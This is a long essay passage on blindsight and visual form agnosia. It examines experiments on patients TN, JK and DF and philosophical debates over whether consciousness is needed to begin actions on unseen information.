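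The two statements can both be true. A man who doesn't rely on his sight to get around might still shift slightly to one side of a chair while being led through a laboratory. Such shifts are very hard to notice when he uses a cane, because the cane touches the chair first. The clinical description is therefore good evidence that TN doesn't trust his vision, but much weaker evidence that his vision has no effect on how he walks.

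De Gelder thinks TN will depend on his cane until somebody convinces him that he can see without knowing it. On this view, he doesn't use the ability because he doesn't know he has it. Yet he had heard the researchers applaud and had probably been told why, and several years later he was still using the cane. Hearing about one success evidently didn't change his habits, but no one seems to have tried the obvious next step of letting him practise on many courses and telling him each time how he had done.

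It is also reasonable for TN to keep his cane. Two good walks in a flat corridor don't justify giving it up. If he might hit every fifth obstacle, he would hurt himself often without it, and with it he can find kerbs and downward steps that nobody has shown he can detect. Because the cane works better than his residual vision, we can't infer from his living as a blind person whether he could use that vision unprompted.

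### Whether the walk was his own

Augusto considers the walk more interesting than correct guessing because no observer imposed a task on TN. TN walked around the obstacles without help, and Augusto takes this as evidence of "cognitive autonomy" in an everyday situation.

If de Gelder's account is accurate, nobody asked TN to avoid anything, listed the ways he might do it or told him to guess where the obstacles were. His detours were therefore unprompted, unlike the answers patients give in an ordinary blindsight experiment.

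But the researchers imposed the walk on him, and he had no purpose of his own in reaching the other end. They chose the corridor, which had only one way to go, and talked him out of using the cane he would normally have used. He also didn't know that he had made any detours, so he can't have decided to make them in the ordinary sense.

Walking also gives TN much of the help that a prompt would. When a box is in his path, he must respond before he hits it, and he can only pass on one side or the other, or stop. He needs no instruction to guess, because going straight on is also a choice. An observer who says nothing during the walk is therefore withholding less help than it seems.

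In TN's detours, information he wasn't aware of changed how he carried out an action already under way, whether it was begun for his own reasons or someone else's. Deciding to act is different because the information gives the person a reason to begin. For example, TN might be tired and cross a room to sit in a chair that he had detected only through his blind field, without touching it or hearing anyone mention it. No one has reported him doing anything like that.

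Some responses begin when no action is under way but still involve no decision. Hervais-Adelman and colleagues describe an experiment by King and Cowey in which a hoop the size of a tennis racket approached monkeys that had lost visual cortex on one side. Two of the three monkeys pulled their heads back when it came from the blind side. De Gelder found something similar in GY and DB when she measured activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Pictures of happy or frightened people set off matching activity in these muscles even when shown on the blind side, and the response was faster than for pictures they could see. Like blinks, such responses happen without prompting but don't serve a goal the person has chosen.

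De Gelder also reports an unusually clean case of shaping. A patient pressed a button whenever a square appeared on his good side. On some trials a second square appeared on his blind side at the same time, and he pressed sooner if it was grey but not if it was purple. De Gelder had chosen a purple that only one type of cone in the eye detects, and the superior colliculus gets no signals from that type. The unseen grey square therefore probably sped up his response through the colliculus, but he would have pressed the button without it.

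If shaping an action counts as using vision, the common claim about blindsight is too strong, because TN used his vision many times on that walk without anyone asking him to. A narrower claim is still plausible, that things in the blind field don't lead patients to begin an action. This would explain how he could cross the corridor so well and still rely on a cane in daily life.

### Reaching and grasping

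Reaching and grasping provide better evidence than walking, because an experimenter can vary one object at a time and repeat the test often. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* reports that some patients with hemianopia can direct a hand towards a small line in the blind field according to its slant while denying any awareness of it. Augusto cites work by Marcel in which a person with blindsight made appropriate grasping movements towards objects on the blind side.

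Striemer, Chapman and Goodale (2009), in *"Real-time" obstacle avoidance in the absence of primary visual cortex*, tested a man who was blind on the left after damage to V1. When he reached out, the path of his hand depended on where obstacles stood on his blind side, even though he didn't see them. The obstacles were stationary, which makes the result surprising given how poorly GY does with still stimuli. Perhaps patients can use information about still objects to guide the hand but not to say whether something is there. If the obstacles came into view suddenly at the start of each trial, that may also have helped.

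Grasping an object requires more detailed visual information than avoiding it. A healthy person's hand begins to open well before it reaches an object, and opens wider for a wider one. Whitwell and colleagues (2011), in *Grasping the non-conscious*, found that a patient with V1 damage on one side did this for objects in the blind field. Helen never seems to have done so, perhaps because she had almost no V1 left on either side, while the patient still had V1 on the other side.

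*Spontaneous in-flight accommodation of hand orientation to unseen grasp targets* (Prentiss and colleagues, 2018) describes a man who was blind in the lower right quarter of his visual field. When he reached for an object there, his wrist turned on the way to suit the angle of its handle, though nobody had told him to turn it. When he had to match the handle's angle without grasping it, his settings showed no sensitivity to the angle.

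Caution is unlikely to explain his failure on the matching task, because a man unwilling to say that he sees a handle can still base a match on his faintest impression of it. The information he used to turn his wrist seems not to have been available for matching at any level of confidence. However, he is only one patient, and others with blindsight do judge the slant of a line above chance when they have to choose.

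In all of these experiments, the experimenters asked the patient to reach and told him when, but didn't mention the obstacle's position, the object's width or the handle's angle. His visual system supplied those details without his being asked about them. This is the same division as in TN's corridor, and it fits the two-streams idea quite well, since the dorsal stream is supposed to fill in the details of movements that a person has chosen for other reasons.

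The person must still have those other grounds. Someone with blindsight who hears a cup being put down on his blind side might well reach for it because of the sound, and his unaware vision might then guide his hand to open to the right width. Neither he nor anybody watching would have any reason to think of blindsight, so uses of this kind could be common in ordinary life without clinicians ever recording them.

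### Two seconds later

Striemer and colleagues then made their patient wait. They blocked his view and had him begin his reach two seconds later. The obstacles in his blind field, which had clearly affected his immediate reaches, now had no effect. Whitwell and colleagues found the same with grip. Their patient's hand opened to suit an unseen object when the grasp was immediate and not when it was delayed. (DF's grip suffers in a similar way when she has to wait.)

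One explanation is that the systems guiding the hand work from what is in front of the eyes at that moment and keep no lasting record. Healthy people who reach for an object after a delay can rely on a memory of what they saw. If a patient never had a percept he could remember, nothing is left to guide his hand once the object is out of view.

This matters because planning takes time and involves actions one hasn't started. Suppose a man wants to finish a sentence, put down his pen and then pick up a glass to the left of a vase. He has to remember where the glass and vase are while he does something else, compare routes for his hand, and perhaps decide not to bother. Information that exists only while he is reaching can improve a reach he has already chosen to make, but it can't help him plan it.

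In daily life the glass usually stays in full view, so the man's hand can use fresh information whenever he reaches. Shaping can therefore still be useful outside the laboratory, but the delay effect limits his use of objects that he has passed or that are now behind something else. A walker covers about two metres in two seconds, so if TN's case is like the others, he might have been roughly that far from a box before any record of it disappeared.

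Some information from a blind field can last two seconds. Monkeys with V1 damage could remember where a light had flashed on the affected side, and when DB's striped patch came in the first interval, he didn't answer until the second interval had ended. He might have managed this by noticing that the second interval felt empty. In both cases the subjects knew in advance that they would have to report one simple fact about the stimulus. The reaching experiments show that patients don't automatically retain an obstacle's position or an object's width, but they don't show whether patients could learn to do so.

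Researchers could test this by training a patient to reach after a delay, starting with a fraction of a second and gradually lengthening it, with feedback after every trial. If the obstacles began to affect his reaches after a two-second delay, information about them would have become available for more than immediate movement. Researchers could then test whether he could also use it to choose which object to pick up.

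### JK, who practised on his own

Most of the people in these experiments had little reason to use their blind fields outside the lab. JK did have a reason, and he spent months trying to use his. He was a 20-year-old athlete in Taiwan, especially good at handball, when a car accident in November 2009 left him blind. Within a few days he couldn't tell day from night with his eyes open. Later he recovered some sense of light and bright colours, but his sight improved very little after that.

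People accused JK of faking his blindness because he had recovered enough at sport to hit a handball and sometimes catch a Frisbee, and because scans over a decade found no obvious damage to his V1. A court found him guilty of fraud. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a branch of government that acts as an ombudsman, then asked researchers whether science could settle the matter. Their report is *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* (Lane, Liou and colleagues, 2024).

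Lane and colleagues first recorded the electrical activity of JK's brain while he looked at 360 pictures of six faces, one of them his own. In a man with normal sight, the response to his own face began to differ from the response to the others about a quarter of a second after the face appeared. JK's responses showed no clear difference. They differed for only 29 milliseconds, at around half a second, and the researchers attributed this to noise.

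They next scanned him while a flashing checkerboard filled his view. The man with normal sight showed activity in the visual cortex on both sides, whereas JK showed only partial activity on the right. Someone faking blindness might weaken this response by defocusing his eyes, so they also scanned both men during tasks that didn't involve vision. Holding one's breath normally increases blood flow throughout the cortex, but in JK the increase was very weak in the outer parts of the visual cortex. While he rested with his eyes closed, his V1 was also poorly connected with other visual areas, which seems hard to fake.

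These results make it likely that JK's visual brain works badly, although each test compared him with only one other person. His left V1 was also thinner than expected in a 2019 scan, but so was a movement area that the researchers used for comparison. The results don't show that he has blindsight, because Lane and colleagues didn't count his catches or give him a forced-choice task. His success rates are his own estimates from an interview years later. He said that his success rate with a Frisbee was about 10 per cent after three months of practice, and that he was much better at hitting a baseball.

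JK's awareness also differs from the usual patient's. He chose "I feel something" and "I don't think that I see anything, but I am not certain" as the best descriptions of his vision, which sounds like type 2 blindsight. But he sometimes sees colour, after a delay. When he enters a tunnel in a car, he still sees the light after the sound has changed. When a yellow handball comes at him, he may see a yellow patch that still seems to be about a foot away after the ball has hit him in the forehead.

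For a while JK tried to use the patch to hit the ball, but this made him worse. He does better when he ignores it and lets himself react. A ball thrown at 10 metres a second travels 3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so even a short delay would put the patch far behind the ball. Lane and colleagues contrast him with other patients, whose remaining awareness helps them to act. If JK's account of ignoring the patch is accurate, his experience is also evidence against the idea that a patient must become aware of something before he can use it well.

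JK was unusual in practising without an experimenter to set the timing, offer him answers or tell him to guess. Because he hoped to recover his sight, he chose to bounce a yellow handball off a wall and try to catch it as it came back. His own throw was his cue to respond. If vision helped him catch the ball, he was using it on his own initiative, but he also knew about his ability and had a strong reason to develop it.

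JK may have caught the ball without using vision. A skilled player who throws a ball at a wall knows roughly where it will return from the throw, and when from the sound of the bounce. JK also attributed his greater success at baseball to the pitcher's more regular movements, which made the release easier to anticipate. The pitcher or thrower usually called out first, and JK could succeed only if he stayed more or less in one place. Counting his catches with and without a blindfold would show how much his vision contributed.

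Even the wall practice mostly trained JK to guide an action he had already begun. He knew there was a ball because he had thrown it, and needed his vision only to put his hand in the right place. The late yellow patch would be little use for noticing a ball that someone else threw without warning. His sight hardly improved in fourteen years, and he now practises less and is getting worse at catching and hitting things.

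## Patient DF: using shape she cannot report in actions she starts herself

DF has visual form agnosia, but she can see roughly where objects are and what colour they are. She can therefore decide for herself to pick one up, whereas JK had to throw the ball himself to know that one was coming. As DF reaches, her hand opens and turns to suit the object's shape, even though she can't describe it.

### DF's injury and what she still sees

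In 1988, when DF was 34, carbon monoxide from a badly vented water heater nearly killed her while she was showering. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she came out of a coma unable to recognise common objects, her husband or her friends by sight. She improved a little over the following weeks but still couldn't identify even the simplest geometric figures.

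The lack of oxygen destroyed DF's lateral occipital cortex in both hemispheres, which healthy people use to recognise objects by shape. Most of V1 survived, and Schenk and Milner report in *Concurrent visuomotor behaviour improves form discrimination* that her visual acuity is normal. Fine detail evidently reaches her brain, yet she can't tell a square block from an oblong one. Many people with much poorer eyesight do this easily, so blurred or dim vision can't explain her difficulty.

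### Posting a card and picking up blocks

The best-known experiments on DF date from 1991. Milner, Goodale and their colleagues put a disc with a large slot in front of her and turned it to a random angle on each trial. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, recalls that DF's reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one. But she had no difficulty when the researchers asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot from an arm's length away. Video recordings showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as she began to reach, so she wasn't finding the angle by bumping into the edges.

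In a second version, DF held a flat plaque and tried to turn it to match the slot while keeping her arm still. She couldn't do it, so her trouble wasn't with putting the angle into words. Yet she posted the same plaque through the slot accurately. She could also turn her hand to match a slot she imagined, so she understood the task and could make the movement.

Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, also tested DF with solid objects. They used blocks that differed in width but had the same area on top, for example 5 by 5 cm and 2.5 by 10 cm, so that she couldn't tell them apart by how much surface she saw. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the correlation between her estimates and the real widths was 0.10. In ten healthy women who later did the same task, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.91.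 When the experimenters told DF a width instead, her correlation rose to 0.78, within the healthy range. When she reached to pick up a block, her hand opened wider for wider blocks, long before she touched the block.

The information that guides DF's hand is more limited than the word "shape" suggests. Milner describes an experiment in which she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole. She succeeded on about half the trials, and on the others she was nearly always off by about 90 degrees. The two strokes of a T are at right angles, so this is what one would expect if her wrist lined up with one stroke and ignored the other. When she reached for a cross, her wrist didn't adjust to its angle at all. She could fit her grip to the gap between two separate objects, but not to the distance between finger holes in a transparent disc.

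DF did better with smooth, pebble-like shapes, placing her finger and thumb at points that gave a stable grip. Marc Himmelbach and his colleagues later compared these grasps with those of 20 healthy people and found that DF's grip points weren't quite as good. She apparently guides her hand using an object's width and the direction of its main axis, with little information about how its parts fit together, but this is enough to pick up most things on a kitchen table.

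### Deciding to reach

DF's remaining sight gives her a reason to begin an action, which TN lacked in the corridor. If she wants the yellow mug, she can pick it out by its colour and reach for it whenever she likes. Milner reports that she reaches accurately for single items around her, even though she has severe trouble judging how they are arranged relative to each other. Hansen (2024), in *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, writes that DF couldn't report the slot's location, when in fact she couldn't report its angle. This matters because a person who didn't know where the slot was would have had no reason to move her hand towards it.

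In the laboratory, the experimenters told DF when to reach, but they never listed possible widths for her to choose from or told her to guess. At home she can decide for herself when to reach, so she almost certainly acts many times a day, unprompted, on widths and orientations she can't report. This is an inference, because the experimenters didn't observe her at home. Whitwell and colleagues mention older case reports that give it some support, in which other people with visual form agnosia grasped objects with surprising accuracy.

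So the common claim that such patients use their unaware abilities only when prompted is probably false for visual form agnosia, at least for simple grasping. But the mug's width affects only how she reaches, much as the obstacles affected how TN walked. To plan with the width, she would have to use it before she reached, or for something other than reaching. Several experiments have tested whether she can.

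### Grasping a block that is no longer there

In *Differences in the Visual Control of Pantomimed and Natural Grasping Movements* (Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor, 1994), DF looked at a block for five seconds and then closed her eyes. About two seconds later, a tone signalled that she should open them and reach. In the first series of trials, the block was still there and she picked it up. In the second, an experimenter had taken it away, and she had to pretend to pick it up from where it had been.

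DF's hand openings for the narrowest and widest blocks hardly overlapped when the block was there, but overlapped completely when it was gone. Ten healthy women still opened their hands wider for wider blocks, even after a 30-second wait.

The two-second wait can't have been the whole problem, because DF also waited in the first series. The difference was that in that series she could see the block again when she reached. Healthy people also seem to work out a real grasp afresh from what they see as they reach. When Goodale and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial at random, students who unexpectedly found the block still there picked it up without hesitation, just as they did when they had known it would stay. When the block was gone, the students could rely on memory, but DF and the blindsight patients who had to wait could not.

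Milner supports this explanation with evidence from healthy people. Magnetic pulses that disrupted a grasping area in the parietal lobe impaired both immediate and delayed grasps, while pulses to the lateral occipital cortex, the area DF has lost, impaired only delayed ones. But Hesse and Schenk concluded from a 2014 study of a patient with visual form agnosia that delayed action doesn't always require the ventral stream.

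DF remembered roughly where the block had been, since after the delay she still reached further and faster for more distant blocks. But the distances differed by at least 10 cm and the widths by at most 2.5 cm, so a crude memory could have been enough for distance but not for width. A finer test used small lights 2.5 degrees apart. DF pointed at them about as accurately as healthy people when she could respond at once, but after ten seconds her errors were three times as large as theirs.

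Two years later, Goodale and colleagues removed the delay. They put the block 7.5 cm to the left of where DF would reach and kept it in full view. She had to imagine an identical block straight ahead and pretend to pick that one up. She did slightly better than after the delay, but her hand openings for the narrowest and widest blocks still overlapped considerably. When she reached for the real blocks, her hand openings didn't overlap at all.

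This result is more informative about planning than the delay result, because DF could see the block the whole time. She could use its width to guide a movement aimed at the block, but very little for a movement aimed 7.5 cm away. Much of planning consists of applying what one sees in one place to another. For example, a person deciding whether a book will fit into a gap on a shelf has to compare the two before picking up the book.

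DF can plan a grasp from memory or from somebody's description. Goodale and colleagues asked her to imagine a pencil, a hazelnut, a table tennis ball, a tangerine, a tennis ball and a grapefruit, and to pretend to pick up each one. The correlation between her hand opening and the object's real size was 0.85, compared with 0.98 when she grasped the actual objects. Her general ability to imagine and plan movements therefore seems fine, and if someone tells her that the orange thing on the table is a tangerine, she can prepare a suitable grasp in advance.

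However, DF's failure to mime isn't a pure measure of what she can't see. MacNeil and Enns (2024), in *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions*, review evidence that mimed grasps differ from real ones in many ways even in healthy people. The hand opens less, moves more slowly and often stays at a fixed opening instead of closing on the object. They also describe a growing view that both visual streams contribute to miming, which might explain why DF did slightly better with the block in view. Magicians, who practise such movements, mime much more realistically than other people when they do it beside a real object, but not when they do it from memory. DF might therefore improve with practice at miming beside a block, and if she did, she would have learned to use its width for miming as well as grasping.

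### Tools held by the wrong part

In 1996, David Carey, Monika Harvey and Milner watched DF pick up tools and cutlery. According to Milner, her hand opened to the right width and turned to the right angle, but she didn't always grasp the object in a way that suited its use. A hammer, for instance, is easy to pick up by the head, but someone who wants to hit a nail should hold the handle.

To choose the handle, a person has to recognise the hammer, know what she will do with it and let that later action determine how she grasps it now. DF can grasp the hammer without doing any of this. According to Milner, people also need the ventral stream to plan a grasp that ends with the hand in a comfortable position, as when someone turns a hand over to pick up an upside-down glass.

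Hansen reports that Carey and his colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of knowledge about what the objects are for. DF probably has the knowledge but can't tell by sight when to apply it. She knew how big a hazelnut and a grapefruit are, so at least some of her knowledge of familiar objects from before her accident survived. Hansen prefers Young's distinction between visual information that helps a person select an action and visual information that helps them carry it out. DF would then have lost much of the first kind and kept much of the second.

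To test whether she lacks the knowledge, researchers could tell her that the next object is a hammer and paint its handle red. If she then took it by the handle, that would show she already knew how to pick up a hammer and needed only a visible sign of where the handle was.

Healthy people can make the same mistake. When Sarah Creem and Dennis Proffitt had volunteers pick up tools during a word-memory task, the volunteers often grasped the wrong part, but their hands still opened and turned correctly. A spatial task didn't have this effect. Choosing a grasp that suits the tool's use therefore seems to compete with other thinking, while fitting the hand to the tool does not.

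### Reading a shape off her own movements

DF has also found ways to get some of this information indirectly, from her own movements. In 1996, Kelly Murphy, Carmen Racicot and Goodale showed her a square block and an oblong one together and told her which to pick up. She chose correctly more often than chance would predict. Healthy people reach straight for the right block, but DF often started towards one and changed course mid-reach. The researchers suggested that she noticed how far her hand had opened and switched blocks when the opening was wrong for the one she wanted.

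If they are right, DF was using width to choose a block, which her ordinary grasps don't let her do. She had to start moving before she could tell which block was which, and she often had to correct herself. But her success may not have come entirely from self-cueing. Schenk and Milner point out that these blocks were easier to tell apart than the ones they used, and that DF's degraded form vision may have helped with her first choice. Her corrections are therefore better evidence of self-cueing than her score.

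In 1997, Chris Dijkerman and Milner found a clearer case. They asked DF to copy a single sloping line onto the sheet of paper next to it. She copied it well, although her failure to match the slot had suggested that she wouldn't be able to. She first traced the line in the air above the original and then made the same movement on her own sheet.

The experimenters told her to stop tracing, and she still copied the lines far better than chance. She looked at each line for a few seconds with her pencil ready on the other sheet, then drew quickly. She explained that she had imagined tracing the line and had drawn it before the imagined movement faded. When the experimenters made her copy each line as soon as it appeared, her copies had no systematic relation to the originals.

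The strategy seems to have been DF's own idea. The experimenters hadn't expected her to succeed, and when they stopped her from using the first version, she came up with a second that they couldn't see. She also knew what she was doing well enough to describe it. She must therefore have known something about the capacity, since imagining a movement along a line is pointless unless you expect the movement to follow it.

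Imagined tracing also solves the delay problem. DF would normally lose the line's angle as soon as she turned to something else, but she can remember a movement for a short time and repeat it elsewhere. This let her use an angle she couldn't report to plan an action in a different place. She is therefore the nearest real counterpart to the hypothetical superblindsight patient, who prompts himself, although he wouldn't need a movement to get his answer.

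But DF doesn't seem to apply the trick widely. She should be able to judge a block's width by imagining grasping it, much as she judged a line's angle by imagining tracing it. In the delay experiment she looked at each block for five seconds, long enough to try this, yet her grip after the delay still didn't match the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues report that her finger-and-thumb estimates of width stayed at chance across two decades of studies. Perhaps she never thought to try the trick with blocks, or perhaps she can remember the direction of an imagined movement better than the opening of an imagined grip. Asking her to imagine grasping the block before each estimate would help distinguish these explanations.

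She may have had little use for the trick outside the laboratory, and Milner doesn't mention her tracing things at home. The trick takes a few seconds per line, and a letter such as E has four lines. She would then have to work out how they join up, the kind of task she had failed at with the T and the cross. Goodale and colleagues noted in 1994 that she couldn't copy even the simplest line drawings. At home she can usually pick up an object and feel its shape in about a second, or recognise it by its colour and texture.

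DF isn't the only patient who has used movement this way. Schenk and Milner cite reports by Kurt Goldstein and Adhémar Gelb (1918) and by Theodor Landis and his colleagues (1982) in which movement helped people with visual form agnosia to recognise what they saw. Such patients may therefore tend to discover self-cueing. They can see that there is a line to trace, whereas a person with blindsight would have to think of tracing something where they see nothing.

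### Naming a shape before grasping it

Schenk and Milner tested whether DF could benefit from a grasp without feeling or watching her hand. When she was 50, they showed her either a square block 6.5 cm wide or an oblong one 7.27 cm wide and asked her which it was. The table shows how often she was right, and the last column shows how often she would have been right judging only by how far her hand opened, using the best possible cut-off.

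| Task | Correct | Expected from her hand opening |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the shape without moving | 49% | – |
| Naming it while reaching to grasp, right hand | 75% | 62% |
| Naming it just before grasping, right hand | 78% | 60% |
| Naming it just before grasping, left hand | 71% | 58% |

In the second task, the experimenters put the block on a motorised carrier so that DF couldn't touch it before she answered. On half the trials, the carrier quickly moved the block away when her hand came within 20 cm, and the experimenters counted only those trials. In the third and fourth tasks, she had to answer before her hand left the start button, so she couldn't have been feeling how far her hand had opened.

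She might still have used the command that her brain was preparing to send to her hand. Schenk and Milner think she didn't, because her answers were more accurate than her grasps. Random errors in the muscles could make a grasp less accurate than the command behind it, but they can't easily explain the results for her left hand. That hand opened equally wide on average for both blocks, yet she named the block correctly 71 per cent of the time when she was about to use it.

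DF's answers weren't reliably better than chance when she pointed at the block instead of grasping it. They were also at chance when she grasped blocks of different shapes but equal width. Her improvement therefore came from the blocks' width, which helped only when she was about to perform an action that needed it. Schenk and Milner conclude that the parts of her brain that make judgments can get some information from the dorsal stream, either directly or through what remains of her ventral stream.

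Preparing a grasp is a more promising basis for planning than tracing in the air, since it took only about a second and no visible movement. If DF prepared three separate grasps for the same block and went with the majority, she would be right about 88 per cent of the time if her errors were independent, which they probably aren't entirely. But the experimenters prompted her by telling her to prepare a grasp, giving her the two possible answers and requiring her to choose one. Schenk and Milner also caution that she may not have seen the blocks any better, and might have been using vague cues like those that help blindsight patients guess.

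In ordinary life, the same information might reach her whenever she is about to pick something up, but it would help little then because she can feel the object a moment later. It would help most when she wanted to choose between objects without touching them, but to get it she would have to prepare to grasp each one without intending to pick it up.

### Whether touch does the work

DF touches the block at the end of every real grasp but not when she estimates its width with her fingers. Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*, argued that this difference in touch could explain why she performs differently on the two tasks. He had her look at a block in a mirror and reach behind the mirror to where it appeared to be. There was no block there to touch, and her hand no longer opened wider for wider blocks. He proposed that she normally guides her grasp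 by combining her poor vision with what she felt on earlier trials.

Whitwell and colleagues replied that reaching for a block that isn't there is miming, which DF was already known to do badly. They repeated the experiment with a real block behind the mirror. This block stayed the same width while the one in the mirror varied from trial to trial, so DF could feel that she had reached something but couldn't learn by touch the width she had just seen. Her hand again opened wider when the block in the mirror was wider.

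This is strong evidence against Schenk's explanation. If DF had been correcting her grip by touch, she should have settled on the single width she kept feeling. The researchers also tested his explanation by letting her pick up the block immediately after each estimate of its width, but her estimates didn't improve.

Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015) report in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia* that healthy people's otherwise natural grasps resemble mimed ones when there is nothing to touch at the end. This supports the reply to Schenk, but the hand opens before it could touch anything, so people must be reacting to earlier trials. If so, DF's first grasp after the experimenters secretly remove the hidden block should still fit the block she sees, and only later grasps should fail to fit it.

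DF's estimates didn't improve, which also bears on whether feedback could teach her to use her ability more widely. She felt the correct width with her fingers after every estimate, which gave her more information than a score sheet would, but she still didn't learn to produce the right width on request. However, nobody told her to prepare a grasp first. Combining that instruction with the feedback might give her both information about the width and a way to check it.

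### Her parietal damage and targets away from her gaze

Researchers first described DF as having a damaged ventral stream and an intact dorsal one, but later scans made that description untenable. Even the earliest scans showed some damage near the border between the parietal and occipital lobes on the left. More recent scans show damage there on both sides, along with widespread thinning of the cortex, and Whitwell and colleagues accept that the damage has grown since her first scan.

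Whether DF can look at a target affects how accurately she points to it. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, had DF and nine healthy women point at red dots between about 6 and 18 degrees from the centre of a screen. When DF could look at the dots, she was as accurate as the healthy women in every condition but one, which included a part of her visual field where she sees poorly. When she had to keep her eyes on a central cross, she made large errors with both hands and on both sides.

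Patients with damage to the dorsal stream typically show this pattern, which neurologists call optic ataxia. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, had earlier suggested that losing the ventral stream could itself impair some movements. They found that DF's errors didn't depend on the hand or the side, whereas damage to only her left parietal lobe should have produced errors that did. Once scans showed damage on both sides, optic ataxia became the simpler explanation. Hesse and colleagues now argue that DF's good grasping can't be due to an intact dorsal stream and needs a new explanation.

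Whitwell and colleagues agree that the parietal damage probably causes DF's errors away from the centre of gaze, but they reply that it spares the area that matters most for grasping. That area, further forward in the parietal lobe, is strongly active when DF grasps objects, although mainly in the right hemisphere. They also cite a patient, MH, who has damage in the same region. His grip is wrong for objects to one side, but only if he has to reach for them. It is normal when they are close to his hand, so his problem seems to be with reaching.

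Brain activity during a grasp can't prove that the active area controls the grasp, and Hesse and colleagues are right that DF no longer shows what an undamaged dorsal stream does alone. Himmelbach and colleagues found that she was slightly worse than healthy people at posting a card, and Whitwell and colleagues, pooling several studies, found a modest deficit in how well her hand fits the blocks. But her estimates of width were no better than chance in those studies, so the gap between grasping and estimating remains far larger in her than in anyone healthy. Another patient with visual form agnosia, JS, shows a similar gap after damage to a different part of the ventral stream.

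DF's errors in reaching for things she isn't looking at limit how she can use her ability on her own. To reach accurately for a cup, she has to look at it first, which means she must already have noticed its colour or movement, or know where she left it. She might have no reason to look at a clear glass at the edge of her view if it appears the same colour as the table behind it.

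## The imagined superblindsight patient: whether self-prompting needs consciousness

DF might overlook a clear glass because it is the same colour as the table, but philosophers have written far more about a glass that a patient overlooks because it is in his blind field. In 1986, Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty person with blindsight would not reach for a glass of water in their blind field. Several philosophers have used his remark to argue that people need consciousness to act on what they perceive. Ned Block replied with a thought experiment about a patient who learns to prompt himself.

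### The thirsty patient and the argument from him

Marcel's remark is an illustration, not an experimental result. In a commentary printed with Block's article, the psychologist N. F. Dixon suspected that very few thirsty patients had been studied near a glass of water. Block and Phillips both note that people with blindsight also lack the form vision to pick out a glass. A man who clearly felt that something was on his left, but had no idea what, wouldn't reach for it either.

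Robert Van Gulick wrote in 1989 that patients never begin actions of their own because of something in the blind field. He concluded that information must normally be part of conscious experience to guide voluntary action. Owen Flanagan changed the glass to a drinking fountain and wrote that the patient would make no move towards it "unless pressed to do so". Their argument has roughly these steps:

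1. People with blindsight have information about things in the blind field, because they guess correctly about them.
2. They never begin an action for their own purposes because of this information.
3. They are not conscious of things in the blind field.
4. Sighted people are conscious of the things they see, and often begin actions because of them.
5. The best explanation of this difference is that the patients lack consciousness of those things.
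6. Therefore, consciousness enables people to use information for their own purposes.

Step 1 is secure. Step 2 is plausible if it concerns only starting an action, since TN's detours adjusted a walk already under way. But "never" is a strong claim when researchers have hardly tested it.

Phillips rejects step 3. If he is right, the argument fails, because the patients would experience things in the blind field and still not act on them. Block accepts step 3 for the sake of argument and takes the patients' word that they experience nothing. He objects that the word "consciousness" changes its meaning between the earlier steps and the conclusion.

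### Experience and access

Block distinguishes two things that people call consciousness. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a person tastes coffee or has a toothache. Block says he can't define phenomenal consciousness without circularity and can only point to examples.

A state is access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

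Block includes the word "rational" in his definition of access to exclude guesses. When a patient says "vertical" because an experimenter has told him to choose, information from the blind field has affected his speech, but he can't reason from it. He could once he heard and believed his own answer, but Block counts that as a separate state. Block admits that he chose this definition mainly to suit his argument. It also makes some real cases hard to classify. For example, GY used a cue in his blind field to prepare for a target elsewhere, which seems more sophisticated than a guess, but nobody showed that he could reason from the cue.

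Block argues that the two kinds of consciousness can occur separately. He describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. In his view, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The philosopher Jennifer Church replied that the person could have noticed it sooner if it had mattered, and may already have been speaking louder because of it. If so, the noise affected the person's behaviour before noon without anyone mentioning it.

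### Whether the argument confuses the two

According to Block, the mistake in the argument is to attribute a function of access to experience. The thirsty patient neither experiences the glass nor has access to information about it. The lack of access explains why he doesn't reach for it, because nobody can plan with information that their planning systems never receive. It doesn't follow that experience plays any part in getting the information to those systems.

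Damage to V1 might remove experience and access separately, just as a power cut turns off the lights and lets the food in the fridge get warm without one causing the other. Alternatively, the loss of experience might cause the loss of access, as Van Gulick and Flanagan's explanation requires, or the loss of access might cause the loss of experience. Block calls their explanation a bold hypothesis and has no objection to people defending it, but he complains that Van Gulick and Flanagan adopt it without noticing the other possibilities.

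That complaint seems too harsh on Flanagan. He wrote explicitly of "subjective awareness" and presented his conclusion as an inference to the best explanation, so he doesn't appear to have confused two meanings of a word. But he did need to compare his explanation with its rivals. The philosopher Michael Tye made the same inference in his commentary on Block. Tye held that the best psychological explanation of why the patient doesn't reach depends ultimately on the patient's lack of experience. He concluded that one function of experience is to pass information from the senses to the systems that produce rational action.

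Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 review also lists intentional behaviour among the things that require consciousness, but they propose that conscious experience is the wide availability of information within the brain. They think the two kinds of consciousness, experience and access, are the same, so they don't move from one to the other by accident. This means they can't use blindsight as evidence that experience causes access, and they need separate evidence that the two are identical.

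The neuropsychologist Martha Farah observed that people who perceive without awareness always perceive less well than normal. She suggested that experience and access both depend on the quality of the information in the visual system. Her explanation fits blindsight well, because a weak signal would make patients less likely both to report an experience and to act. To test it, researchers have to compare stimuli that a patient judges equally accurately but experiences differently.

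In Persaud and his colleagues' 2011 betting experiment, GY was equally accurate on both sides but reported awareness far less often on the blind side. This counts against Farah's explanation of the difference in awareness, at least if accuracy is a fair measure of the quality of the information. GY was also equally willing to bet on both sides, which counts against the idea that people must experience what information is about before they can act on it. However, he may have relied on his general record and needed experience to know which particular answers to trust.

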